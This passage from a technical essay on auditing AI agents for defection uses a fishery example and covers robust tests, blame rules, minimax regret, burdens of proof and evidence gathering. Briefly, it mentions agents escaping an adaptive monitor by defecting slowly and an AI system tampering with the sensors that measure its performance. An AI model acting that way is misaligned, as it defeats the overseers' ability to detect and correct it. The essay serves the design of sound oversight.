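More observations make the auditor more decisive but don't make the set more accurate. With 4,000 observations and a set that allows for errors of up to 0.05, the auditor would catch the defector 99.5% of the time but would also accuse the innocent agent practically every time. If the set allows for errors of up to 0.1, the auditor would practically never catch the defector, however long the log. The result changes at the breakdown value of 0.07, where the lowest baseline equals the defector's 55%.

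These figures are calculated as if the observations were independent. Allowing for correlation between periods lowers all three thresholds by about two points. With errors of up to 0.05, the chance of catching the defector then falls to about 21% and the chance of accusing the innocent agent falls to about 71%, which is still a poor trade-off.

The most cautious auditor, who allows for errors of 0.1, can still catch serious offenders. If an agent's harvesting left the stock healthy only 40% of the time, this auditor would accuse it about 99% of the time.

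### Least favourable models

Statisticians have studied tests of this kind since the 1960s. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, survey methods for choosing between two hypotheses when each allows a set of probability distributions. The usual approach is to find the least favourable pair, meaning the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. The best test for this pair performs at least as well on every other pair. In the fishery, the innocent distribution comes from the model with the lowest baseline, and the guilty one from the mildest defection the auditor wants to catch.

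Peter Huber published the first result of this kind in 1965, for data in which a small fraction of the entries could be arbitrary. Suppose a boat's tracker places it in a closed area in one period out of 10,000 if the boat is cooperating and in one out of 10 if it is defecting. One such entry would be 1,000 times as likely under defection, enough to decide most cases. But if 1% of the entries could be false, a cooperating boat might appear in the closed area in about 1% of periods, and the entry would be only about 10 times as likely under defection. Huber's test limits the weight of each observation in this way, so one faulty tracker reading isn't enough to convict an agent.

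No test can separate the hypotheses if the two sets overlap. With errors of up to 0.1, the ambiguity set includes a climate in which restraint gives a persistence of 0.70 and a recovery probability of 0.367. In a milder climate, a defector's harvesting could produce the same two numbers. The stock's history would then have the same probability distribution in both cases, so any test based on it would lead the auditor to accuse both agents equally often. If the auditor may accuse the innocent agent at most 5% of the time, the chance of catching the defector is also at most 5%. The threshold of 45.9% catches this defector only 0.01% of the time, less often than accusing 5% of agents at random would.

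Fauß and colleagues say critics often call the minimax approach "too pessimistic", sometimes with good reason and just as often because of misconceptions. In the fishery, that criticism is fair if the least favourable model combines errors that can't occur together. If the auditor is unsure only about how changeable the climate is, errors of up to 0.1 give a lowest baseline of 62.5%. The auditor can then accuse below 58.5% and catch the defector 92% of the time, compared with 0.01% when the errors are independent.

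### Blackstone consistency

The 5% limit still allows some innocent agents to be accused. Blackstone consistency, the requirement that uncertainty never increase an agent's blame, is stricter. Triantafyllou and colleagues meet it with the minimum-blame rule described earlier, and their main example measures blame by the Shapley value. Under this measure, an agent's blame is how much the team's result improves when that agent's conduct is corrected, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could be corrected one at a time.

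If βᵢ(π) is agent i's blame when the agents follow the joint policies π, the rule assigns it

min βᵢ(π), taken over all the joint policies π in the set.

A weaker requirement, validity, is that total blame not exceed the loss the team caused. The auditor can meet it by assuming that the agents followed the best-performing policies in the set. This protects the group from excess blame but not each member, because an individual's blame can be higher under those policies than under the true ones.

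In the simulations mentioned earlier, point estimates of the policies over-blamed agents, and the minimum-blame rule assigned less blame as uncertainty grew. The simulations used two settings. In one, two agents steered the same figure across a grid, and the second could override the first for a small penalty. In the other, four agents repeatedly chose between two levels of a graph, and the team scored when two of them were on each level. The valid rule sometimes over-blamed an individual agent too. When Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the minimum-blame rule's caution to a simpler measure, which blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, no agent received any blame even at fairly low levels of uncertainty.

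All of this uncertainty concerns what the agents did. The simulations and Mu and Najib's example of two cars at a snowy junction both treat the environment's transition probabilities as known. But the argument for the minimum-blame rule applies to any kind of uncertainty, so the auditor can take the minimum over environment models instead of policies.

In the snowy junction example, let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that the first and second cars fail to stop when they brake. The first car's blame is ½(1 − f₁)(1 + f₂) and the second's is ½(1 − f₂)(1 + f₁). With f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = 0.6, these equal the 0.64 and 0.24 given earlier. If each probability may be wrong by up to 0.1, the first car's blame could be as low as 0.525, when f₁ is 0.3 and f₂ is 0.5. The second car's could be as low as 0.165, when f₁ is 0.1 and f₂ is 0.7.

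The two minimum values add up to 0.69, although the total is at least 0.79 under every model in the set. The rule judges the first car using a model in which that car had poor grip, and judges the second using a model in which the first car had good grip. This gives each driver the benefit of the doubt, but at least 0.10 of the blame is assigned to neither, because no single model supports both verdicts.

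The tendency of point estimates to over-blame may not carry over to errors in the environment model. In the simulations, random errors in the estimated policies probably made the teams look less well coordinated than they were, but an error in an environment model can make an estimate either too high or too low. The estimate of 0.64 for the first car is too high if the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, but too low if they are 0.1 and 0.7, which give a correct figure of 0.765.

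An auditor would also have to compare the agents with the reference policy when assigning blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare them with the best possible joint conduct, which can be unfair. They describe a crash between a driver who ran a stop sign and one who kept to the speed limit. The first couldn't have avoided the collision by driving differently, but the second would probably have avoided it by speeding, so a measure based only on outcomes puts more blame on the second. Using the reference policy would avoid this, since a cooperating driver wouldn't be expected to speed.

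Even with a suitable measure, the minimum-blame rule does not account for whether blaming an agent too little does more harm than blaming it too much.

### Minimising the largest regret

The 5% limit doesn't weigh the two mistakes against each other either. Manski points out that medical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better than the old one and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better. Nothing in the theory of hypothesis testing, he notes, justifies these figures. They also don't depend on how much harm each mistake does. A 5% chance of false accusation may be acceptable if the agent would only get a warning, but too high if it would be shut down.

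To take the harm into account, let L_F be the loss from a false accusation and L_M the loss from an excused defection, both compared with the correct verdict. If the probability of guilt is p, accusing has an expected loss of (1 − p)L_F and clearing has an expected loss of pL_M. An auditor who knows p should accuse if it is above

p* = L_F/(L_F + L_M).

The auditor usually doesn't know p. Suppose there are 100 past cases with records like this one. Later evidence proved defection in 30 and innocence in 10, and nobody resolved the other 60. So the share of defectors among the 100 is between 30% and 90%. If the new case is like the old ones, p is between 0.3 and 0.9.

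The minimax-regret rule deals with this range by looking at regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the true value of p. Accusing is a mistake if p is below p*, and the regret is then

(1 − p)L_F − pL_M = (L_F + L_M)(p* − p).

Clearing is a mistake if p is above p*, and its regret is (L_F + L_M)(p − p*). The largest regret from accusing occurs at p = 0.3, and the largest from clearing at p = 0.9. Accusing therefore has the smaller maximum if

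p* − 0.3 < 0.9 − p*, or equivalently p* < 0.6.

So the auditor accuses if the midpoint of the range, 0.6, exceeds L_F/(L_F + L_M), which is true when a false accusation is less than 1.5 times as bad as an excused defection. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) derives the same midpoint rule for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, but knows only a range for the probability of illness.

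If a false accusation has a loss of 2 and an excused defection has a loss of 1, p* is 0.67. The auditor clears the agent because the largest regret from clearing is 0.7, compared with 1.1 from accusing.

The auditor could reduce the largest regret further by randomising the verdict. A formula in *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) balances the worst losses from the two errors. Under this formula, the auditor would accuse with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 1.1), or 0.39, which lowers the largest regret from 0.7 to 0.43. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that for a large class of problems, every minimax-regret rule randomises for some data. Randomising may suit a health service that can give different treatments to similar patients, but it is much harder to defend as a way of deciding guilt,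 because two agents with identical records could receive opposite verdicts.

The midpoint rule depends only on the two ends of the range. If the auditor decided that p might be as low as 0.1, the midpoint would fall to 0.5, even if almost nobody took 0.1 seriously. Dominitz and Manski think the usual choice between fully admitting a possibility and excluding it is too rigid. They propose giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regret by that degree. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1.

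Suppose the auditor considers guilt probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and gives the first a degree of 0.5 and the others a degree of 1. With losses of 2 and 1 as before, the largest weighted regret from accusing falls from 1.1 to 0.55, while the largest from clearing stays at 0.7, so the auditor now accuses. Weighting possibilities by degree avoids a sudden jump when one enters or leaves the set, but the auditor has to justify the 0.5, and Dominitz and Manski have yet to test whether people find such numbers useful in practice.

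### Worst-case loss and the burden of proof

An auditor could instead choose the verdict with the smaller worst-case loss, without measuring that loss relative to the other verdict's loss in the same case. In the example, accusing loses at most 0.7L_F and clearing loses at most 0.9L_M, so the auditor accuses if L_F is less than about 1.29L_M.

The two rules disagree when L_F is 1.4 and L_M is 1. The worst-case loss is 0.98 from accusing and 0.9 from clearing, so the worst-case rule favors clearing the agent. The minimax-regret rule counts only the loss that the other verdict would have avoided. Accusing has a maximum regret of 0.68, when p is 0.3 and clearing would have lost 0.3. Clearing has a maximum regret of 0.76, when p is 0.9 and accusing would have lost 0.14, so this rule favors accusing.

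The two rules no longer differ if p could be anything from 0 to 1. Both then choose the verdict that would do less harm if wrong, whatever the evidence. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds the same when nothing restricts a patient's probability of illness.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* reports that, with partial information, maximising the worst-case outcome often leads to rules that ignore the data. Judging by regret can make use of that data. For example, if leaving the agent alone has a known result, and accusing it might do more harm than good under some admitted model, the rule with the best worst case is never to accuse, whatever the log contains.

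A burden of proof is simpler because it sets the verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. An accusation needs the support of every admitted possibility if the burden is on the auditor, while clearing the agent needs that support if the burden is on the agent. The four rules compare as follows for a guilt probability between 0.3 and 0.9.

| Rule | Accuse if L_F/L_M is below |
|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the auditor | 0.43 |
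| Smallest worst-case loss | 1.29 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.5 |
| Burden of proof on the agent | 9 |

If we read Blackstone's maxim about ten guilty people and one innocent to mean that a false accusation is ten times as bad as an excused defection, an auditor would clear this agent under all four rules. If the two mistakes are equally bad, only an auditor who bears the burden of proof would clear it.

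Placing the burden of proof on the agent can be very harsh when the environment model is doubtful. In the fishery, the agent would have to match the highest baseline in the set, which is 75% with errors of up to 0.05. Even with the same 5% allowance for bad luck, it would need a healthy stock in at least 71.4% of the observations. An agent that followed the reference policy and had a true baseline of 66.7%, as the auditor's original model predicts, would fail 98% of the time.

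The argument for placing the burden on the agent is strongest when excusing a defector could lead to a disaster that nobody has modelled. Dominitz and Manski represent such surprises by adding an unnamed possibility with a degree of membership and a limit on how bad it could be. In the example with losses of 2 and 1, suppose this possibility has a degree of 0.1 and that clearing the agent could then lead to a loss up to 12 greater than accusing it would. The weighted regret from clearing rises to 1.2, above the 1.1 from accusing, so the auditor accuses. This is a version of the precautionary principle. However, Dominitz and Manski admit that it may be hard to choose a degree of membership for something nobody can name, and an accusation could have unforeseen consequences too.

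The burden of proof also affects who gains from keeping the model vague. If the auditor bears it, an operator benefits from hiding its costs. In the pricing simulation, a wide range of plausible costs cleared the overcharging seller. If the agent bears it, the auditor has little reason to improve a poor model, since a wider set of plausible models produces more accusations. The auditor can divide the burden, as in the pricing audits that count missing data against the seller. Missing fuel records can count against the operator in the same way, but uncertainty about how fast fish breed in warmer water shouldn't count against the agent, which can't find out any more easily than the auditor can.

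### When false alarms end cooperation

The loss from a false accusation can extend well beyond the accused agent. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. The price falls if a member cheats by producing more, but also if demand is weak. To deter cheating, the members treat any price below an agreed trigger as a sign of cheating and respond with a price war for a fixed number of periods.

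If the threat of a price war keeps cartel members from cheating, weak demand causes every price war. The members know this, but they still punish one another for low prices when nobody has cheated, because cheating would become profitable if low prices went unpunished.

The same reasoning applies to the repeated game used earlier, in which mutual cooperation pays each agent 3 per period, mutual defection pays 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.65. Suppose an audit follows each period. It raises a false alarm with probability q if both agents cooperated, and a correct one with probability d if one of them defected. After an alarm, both agents defect for N periods and then resume cooperation. If V is the value of continuing to cooperate and W the value of starting a punishment, an agent facing temptation T will cooperate as long as

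T − 3 ≤ δ(d − q)(V − W).

Deterrence therefore depends on how much defection raises the probability of an alarm, d − q. An audit that raises alarms equally often after cooperation and defection deters nobody, however harsh the punishment.

With perfect audits and permanent punishment, cooperation was sustainable up to T = 6.71. Suppose instead that the audits are as accurate as those in the table and that the true baseline is the lowest the auditor allows for, so innocent agents face the full 5% risk. The limit then falls to 6.23 if the auditor allows for no model error (d = 99.9%) and to 4.16 if the auditor allows for errors of 0.05 (d = 39%).

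At the original temptation of 4, both audits can sustain cooperation. With the more accurate audit, one period of punishment is enough. A false alarm occurs on average once in every 20 cooperative periods, so the agents cooperate about 95% of the time. With the less accurate audit, punishment must last five periods to deter defection, and the agents cooperate only 80% of the time, even though neither ever defects. Each false alarm then reduces the two agents' combined payoff by 20, before discounting. An auditor who counted only the fine on the accused agent would set L_F far too low.

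The risk of a false accusation grows with the number of agents. If the auditor checks five innocent agents in each round, and each has an independent 5% chance of being falsely accused, the chance of at least one false accusation per round is 23%. An arrangement that collapses at the first accusation would last between four and five rounds on average. Reducing each agent's risk to 1% would extend this to about 20 rounds. But with errors of up to 0.05 in the model, that reduction would lower the chance of catching the 55% defector from 39% to 17%.

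Agents that retaliate on their own can prolong the damage. If two agents each copy what they believe the other did last time, one false report of defection leads the first to defect, the second defects in response, and they keep taking turns until something interrupts them. The safe tests described for cartels reduce this danger because an agent that follows the reference policy almost never fails them.

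Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that fixed baselines raise false alarms when agents legitimately learn. An auditor might try to prevent these by continually updating the baseline, but they found that an agent can then escape detection by defecting slowly enough.

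## What to do when the verdict is undetermined

With independent errors of up to 0.1, the fishery audit's verdict is undetermined, and a longer log of the agent's harvesting would not change that. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence and has to decide how to treat the agent while collecting it.

### Choosing the next measurement

Suppose the auditor can measure either persistence or recovery next. The table shows what would remain undetermined after each measurement if it confirmed the original estimate. The thresholds assume a 5% error rate and 400 independent observations.

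| What the auditor learns | Baseline | Accuse below | Verdict on 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 50.0% to 83.3% | 45.9% | undetermined |
| Recovery is exactly 0.4 | 57.1% to 80.0% | 53.1% | undetermined |
| Persistence is exactly 0.8 | 60.0% to 71.4% | 56.0% | accuse |
| The errors are linked through changeability | 62.5% to 75.0% | 58.5% | accuse |

Of the two measurements, only persistence would let the auditor reach a finding from the observed 55%. The last row does not require a better estimate of either probability. If records from several fisheries showed that persistence is low where recovery is high, the auditor could rule out a climate that is bad for both.

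The finding based on persistence is narrow. Allowing for correlation between periods lowers its threshold from 56.0% to about 53%, so the auditor would need a log of nearly 800 periods at the same 55%.

The auditor also can't know before measuring persistence that it will be 0.8. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) therefore ranks experiments by "epistemic potency", the amount by which an experiment is guaranteed to narrow the range. The fishery's range is 33.3 points wide. Measuring persistence leaves at most 12.5 points, a potency of 20.8, while measuring recovery can leave as many as 25, a potency of 8.3.

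But an accusation depends only on the lower end of the range. If persistence turned out to be 0.7, or recovery 0.3, the lowest baseline would still be 50.0%, so neither measurement is certain to help. With 400 independent observations, measuring a persistence above about 0.79 or a recovery probability above about 0.43 would lead to a finding. If every value in each interval were equally likely, measuring persistence would lead to a finding 54% of the time and measuring recovery 34% of the time. *Modeling the Modeler* (2024) proves that an analyst's ranking of experiments meets certain consistency conditions exactly when it orders them by the expected value of what they identify. Ranking them this way requires probabilities, which the ambiguity set doesn't supply.

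With zero tolerance, neither measurement alone could clear the agent. Even at a persistence of 0.7, a recovery probability of 0.5 would put the baseline at 62.5%. If an auditor plans only one measurement, the agent can fail the test but can't pass it, so it is fairer to plan both from the start.

The best pair of measurements may leave out the best single one. Maringgele and Etesami bound the effect of physical activity on avoiding diabetes, using US health survey data that leave a range 0.86 wide. A trial that made people active would narrow the range by at least 0.50, and one that made them inactive would narrow it by at least 0.36. But if the analyst also knows how often activity causes diabetes in people who would otherwise avoid it, the guaranteed narrowing rises to 0.78 with the trial of inactivity and stays at 0.50 with the trial of activity. No experiment can show the same person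 both active and inactive, so in practice the analyst would have to assume that frequency. Maringgele and Etesami assign costs to assumptions as well as experiments, so an analyst can compare the two.

The probability with the greatest influence on the baseline may be the wrong one to sample next. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that may slip on five types of terrain. Its estimated travel time is most sensitive to the slip probability on a terrain that already has 60 samples. One more sample there would lower the worst-case travel time by only 0.07 steps, compared with 2.74 steps for a terrain with 12 samples. Sampling a third terrain would not help, because it is not on the route. In tests on two larger models, choosing samples by their effect on the worst case moved the estimate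 toward the true value faster than sampling evenly or sampling the probability with the widest interval.

The same reversal can occur in the fishery. At the original estimates, an error in persistence changes the baseline twice as much as an equal error in recovery. But suppose the auditor has records of 100 healthy periods and 50 depleted ones. If the observed rates stay the same, another 50 depleted periods would raise the lowest baseline by about 3.5 points, while another 50 healthy ones would raise it by less than 2.

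### When another measurement is worth its cost

Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, propose reporting an "A-value", the highest cost at which it is still worth delaying a decision in order to collect more data. They calculate it from an estimate and its standard error, using minimax regret. For 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout after each, the median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean $310,000. If another study cost $500,000, it would be worth running for only three of the programmes.

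The method assumes an unbiased estimate and leaves out benefits lost during the delay, but an auditor has to allow for a biased model and for the damage a defector could do during that time. In the earlier example, with a guilt probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and losses of 2 and 1, the better of the two verdicts had a maximum regret of 0.7. By the same reasoning, an inquiry that found the exact probability would be worth up to 0.7, minus the damage done during the delay.

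The auditor may not need to narrow the range to a single point. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* shows that when the possible model error is at most about 1.25 standard errors of the estimate, the minimax-regret decision is the same as if there were no model error. With 400 independent observations of the stock, that limit is about 3 points in either direction. The result assumes that wrongly accusing the agent is as bad as wrongly clearing it when the surplus or shortfall is the same size, so it doesn't suit an auditor who considers false accusation worse.

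### What each source of evidence can settle

**Independent sensors.** The 55% is doubtful if it comes from the agent's own reports. According to the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *What is Fisheries-Independent Data?*, changes in boats, gear or methods make harvesters' data hard to interpret, and closed seasons and market prices can bias the data further. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes measurement tampering, a more direct problem in which an AI system interferes with the sensors that measure its performance.

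Surveys that the agent can't influence avoid both problems. NOAA Fisheries, the US agency for ocean fishing, uses bottom-trawl surveys alongside catch data for its stock assessments. A survey can show how often the stock was healthy, but it provides evidence about the baseline only if it covers waters where crews held back.

**Randomised trials.** A trial of the reference policy measures the baseline more directly and provides data on actions that the agent's log may lack. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that if a log doesn't cover the situations another policy would lead to, more data of the same kind can't guarantee an improvement without further assumptions. Steier recommends reporting intervals when coverage is poor, and not deploying a new policy until more data are available.

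*Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) presents a trial design for participants who affect one another while conditions change, such as drivers on a ride-sharing platform. The design divides time into blocks and the participants into groups within each block, then randomly assigns each group one of two policies. An observation counts only if everyone who could have affected it followed the same policy for the last few periods. In the fishery, five periods would reduce the influence of earlier harvesting to about 1%.

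If all the boats share one stock, they can switch between restrained and ordinary harvesting at random times. This is a switchback experiment, which *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (2025) describes as one way to handle effects that carry over between periods.

Jia and colleagues assume that the policies don't change who affects whom, but boats may move to grounds where others are holding back. Their estimate also compares everyone following one policy with everyone following the other, but an auditor of one boat needs to know what happens when that boat holds back and the others respond.

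Such trials can take a long time. Even with a log of 4,000 periods at 55%, a persistence estimate of 0.8 from a trial would have to be accurate to within about 0.025 to support a finding, which takes about 1,000 healthy periods of restraint.

**Comparison agents.** The auditor can compare the accused agent with the boats that carry observers, described earlier, whose harvests also reflect costs that the auditor failed to model. But these boats must be far enough away that the accused agent doesn't affect their catch and close enough to share its climate, and there may be no such boats.

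**Configuration records.** In the pricing simulation, a reliable record of the overcharging seller's cost would have ruled out high cost as an excuse. Hartline and colleagues distinguish a seller that enters a false cost from one that enters its true cost but whose algorithm still settles on a collusive price. Comparing the entered cost with the seller's bills would show which had happened. But the simulated sellers overcharged even when their true costs were entered, so a correct entry doesn't prove that a seller priced competitively. Similarly, a record that an agent was given acceptable goals doesn't prove that it behaved acceptably.

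### What more data cannot settle

*Producing Policy Recommendations* uses "ambiguity" to mean doubt that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. An auditor can resolve some ambiguity by collecting a different kind of data, such as from a trial of restraint. But even an auditor who knows every transition probability may be unable to determine what would have happened in a particular episode, as in Lally and colleagues' tests.

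A trial also can't reproduce past seasons. If the climate has kept changing, the persistence measured today may differ from what the agent faced. When only doubts like these remain, the auditor should stop taking measurements and close the case as undetermined, or limit the charge to the agent's average conduct if the evidence supports that.

### Interim responses

While waiting for evidence, an auditor can choose a response that does little harm to an innocent agent, such as extra logging, an observer on board or a temporary catch limit. Suppose such a response causes a loss of 0.1 if the agent is innocent and prevents 60% of the harm if the agent is a defector. With the same guilt probabilities and losses as before, the response's largest regret is 0.17, compared with 0.7 for clearing the agent and 1.2 for accusing it.

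The auditor could also require the agent to follow the reference policy in randomly chosen periods. Unless the auditor has misjudged the agent's costs or information, a cooperating agent would lose almost nothing, because it already follows that policy. A defector would lose its gains in those periods, and the auditor would get a switchback trial of the reference policy.

A partial penalty can still be severe for an innocent agent. The minimax-regret rule in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* allows partial responses when model error is large. In the fishery, it would impose about 85% of the full penalty even on an innocent agent, because the shortfall could be anywhere from −5.0 to 28.3 points and most of that range is above zero.

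Other agents also must not treat an interim measure as proof of defection, because if the measure triggered the retaliation described earlier, it could do as much damage as a false accusation. Giving each measure an expiry date prevents an unresolved suspicion from leading to a permanent penalty.

### Repeating the audit

The auditor should repeat the audit when the result of a planned measurement arrives or the environment changes again. Maringgele and Etesami suggest running a small batch of experiments and recalculating the range before choosing the next batch. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that more informative experiments are still more valuable to a decision-maker who considers the worst case over a set of prior beliefs.

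An auditor who checks often can use e-values, which Epanomeritakis and Viviano mention, instead of the confidence sequences described earlier. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the agent is innocent, so it reaches 20 for an innocent agent at most 5% of the time. The auditor can calculate one for each new batch of data, given the earlier batches, and multiply them together. If the agent is innocent, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%, however often the auditor checks.

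### Fixing the ambiguity set in advance

No such correction protects an auditor who changes the ambiguity set to suit the result. Suppose the auditor announces a set that treats the errors as independent, sees that 55% is above its threshold of 45.9%, and then decides that the errors must be linked through changeability. The threshold rises to 58.5%, and the agent is classed as a defector. If an innocent agent faced a persistence of 0.7 and a recovery probability of 0.4, an auditor who always made this switch would accuse it about 70% of the time while still quoting an error rate of 5%. Widening the set after seeing the result can likewise excuse a defector.

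New evidence is a good reason to change the set, provided the auditor decided beforehand how each possible result would change it. The 5% must also cover measurement error. The auditor also has to accept results that help the agent. If persistence turned out to be 0.65, outside the original interval, the auditor should widen the set and check whether the recovery interval was too narrow for the same reason.

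### What an audit report should state

For the fishery, before any further measurement, the report would contain:

- **Reference policy:** restrained harvesting, defined precisely enough for someone else to apply it, and whether changed incentives can excuse a departure from it.
- **Ambiguity set:** persistence from 0.7 to 0.9 and recovery from 0.3 to 0.5, with independent errors, the reasons for those limits, the date the auditor fixed them and any later changes.
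- **Range:** a baseline of 50.0% to 83.3% and a shortfall of −5.0 to 28.3 points, with the tolerance and the verdict.
- **Breakdown value:** 0.07 for equal errors in both probabilities at zero tolerance, before allowing for bad luck.
- **Error rates:** at most a 5% chance of accusing an innocent agent if the set contains the true model, and a 0.01% chance of catching a defector that keeps the stock healthy 55% of the time, both for independent observations.

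The last figure is easy to leave out, but without it a reader might take "undetermined" as a point in the agent's favour. A report with an undetermined verdict should also state the next measurement, the results that would change the verdict, and the date when any interim measures end.
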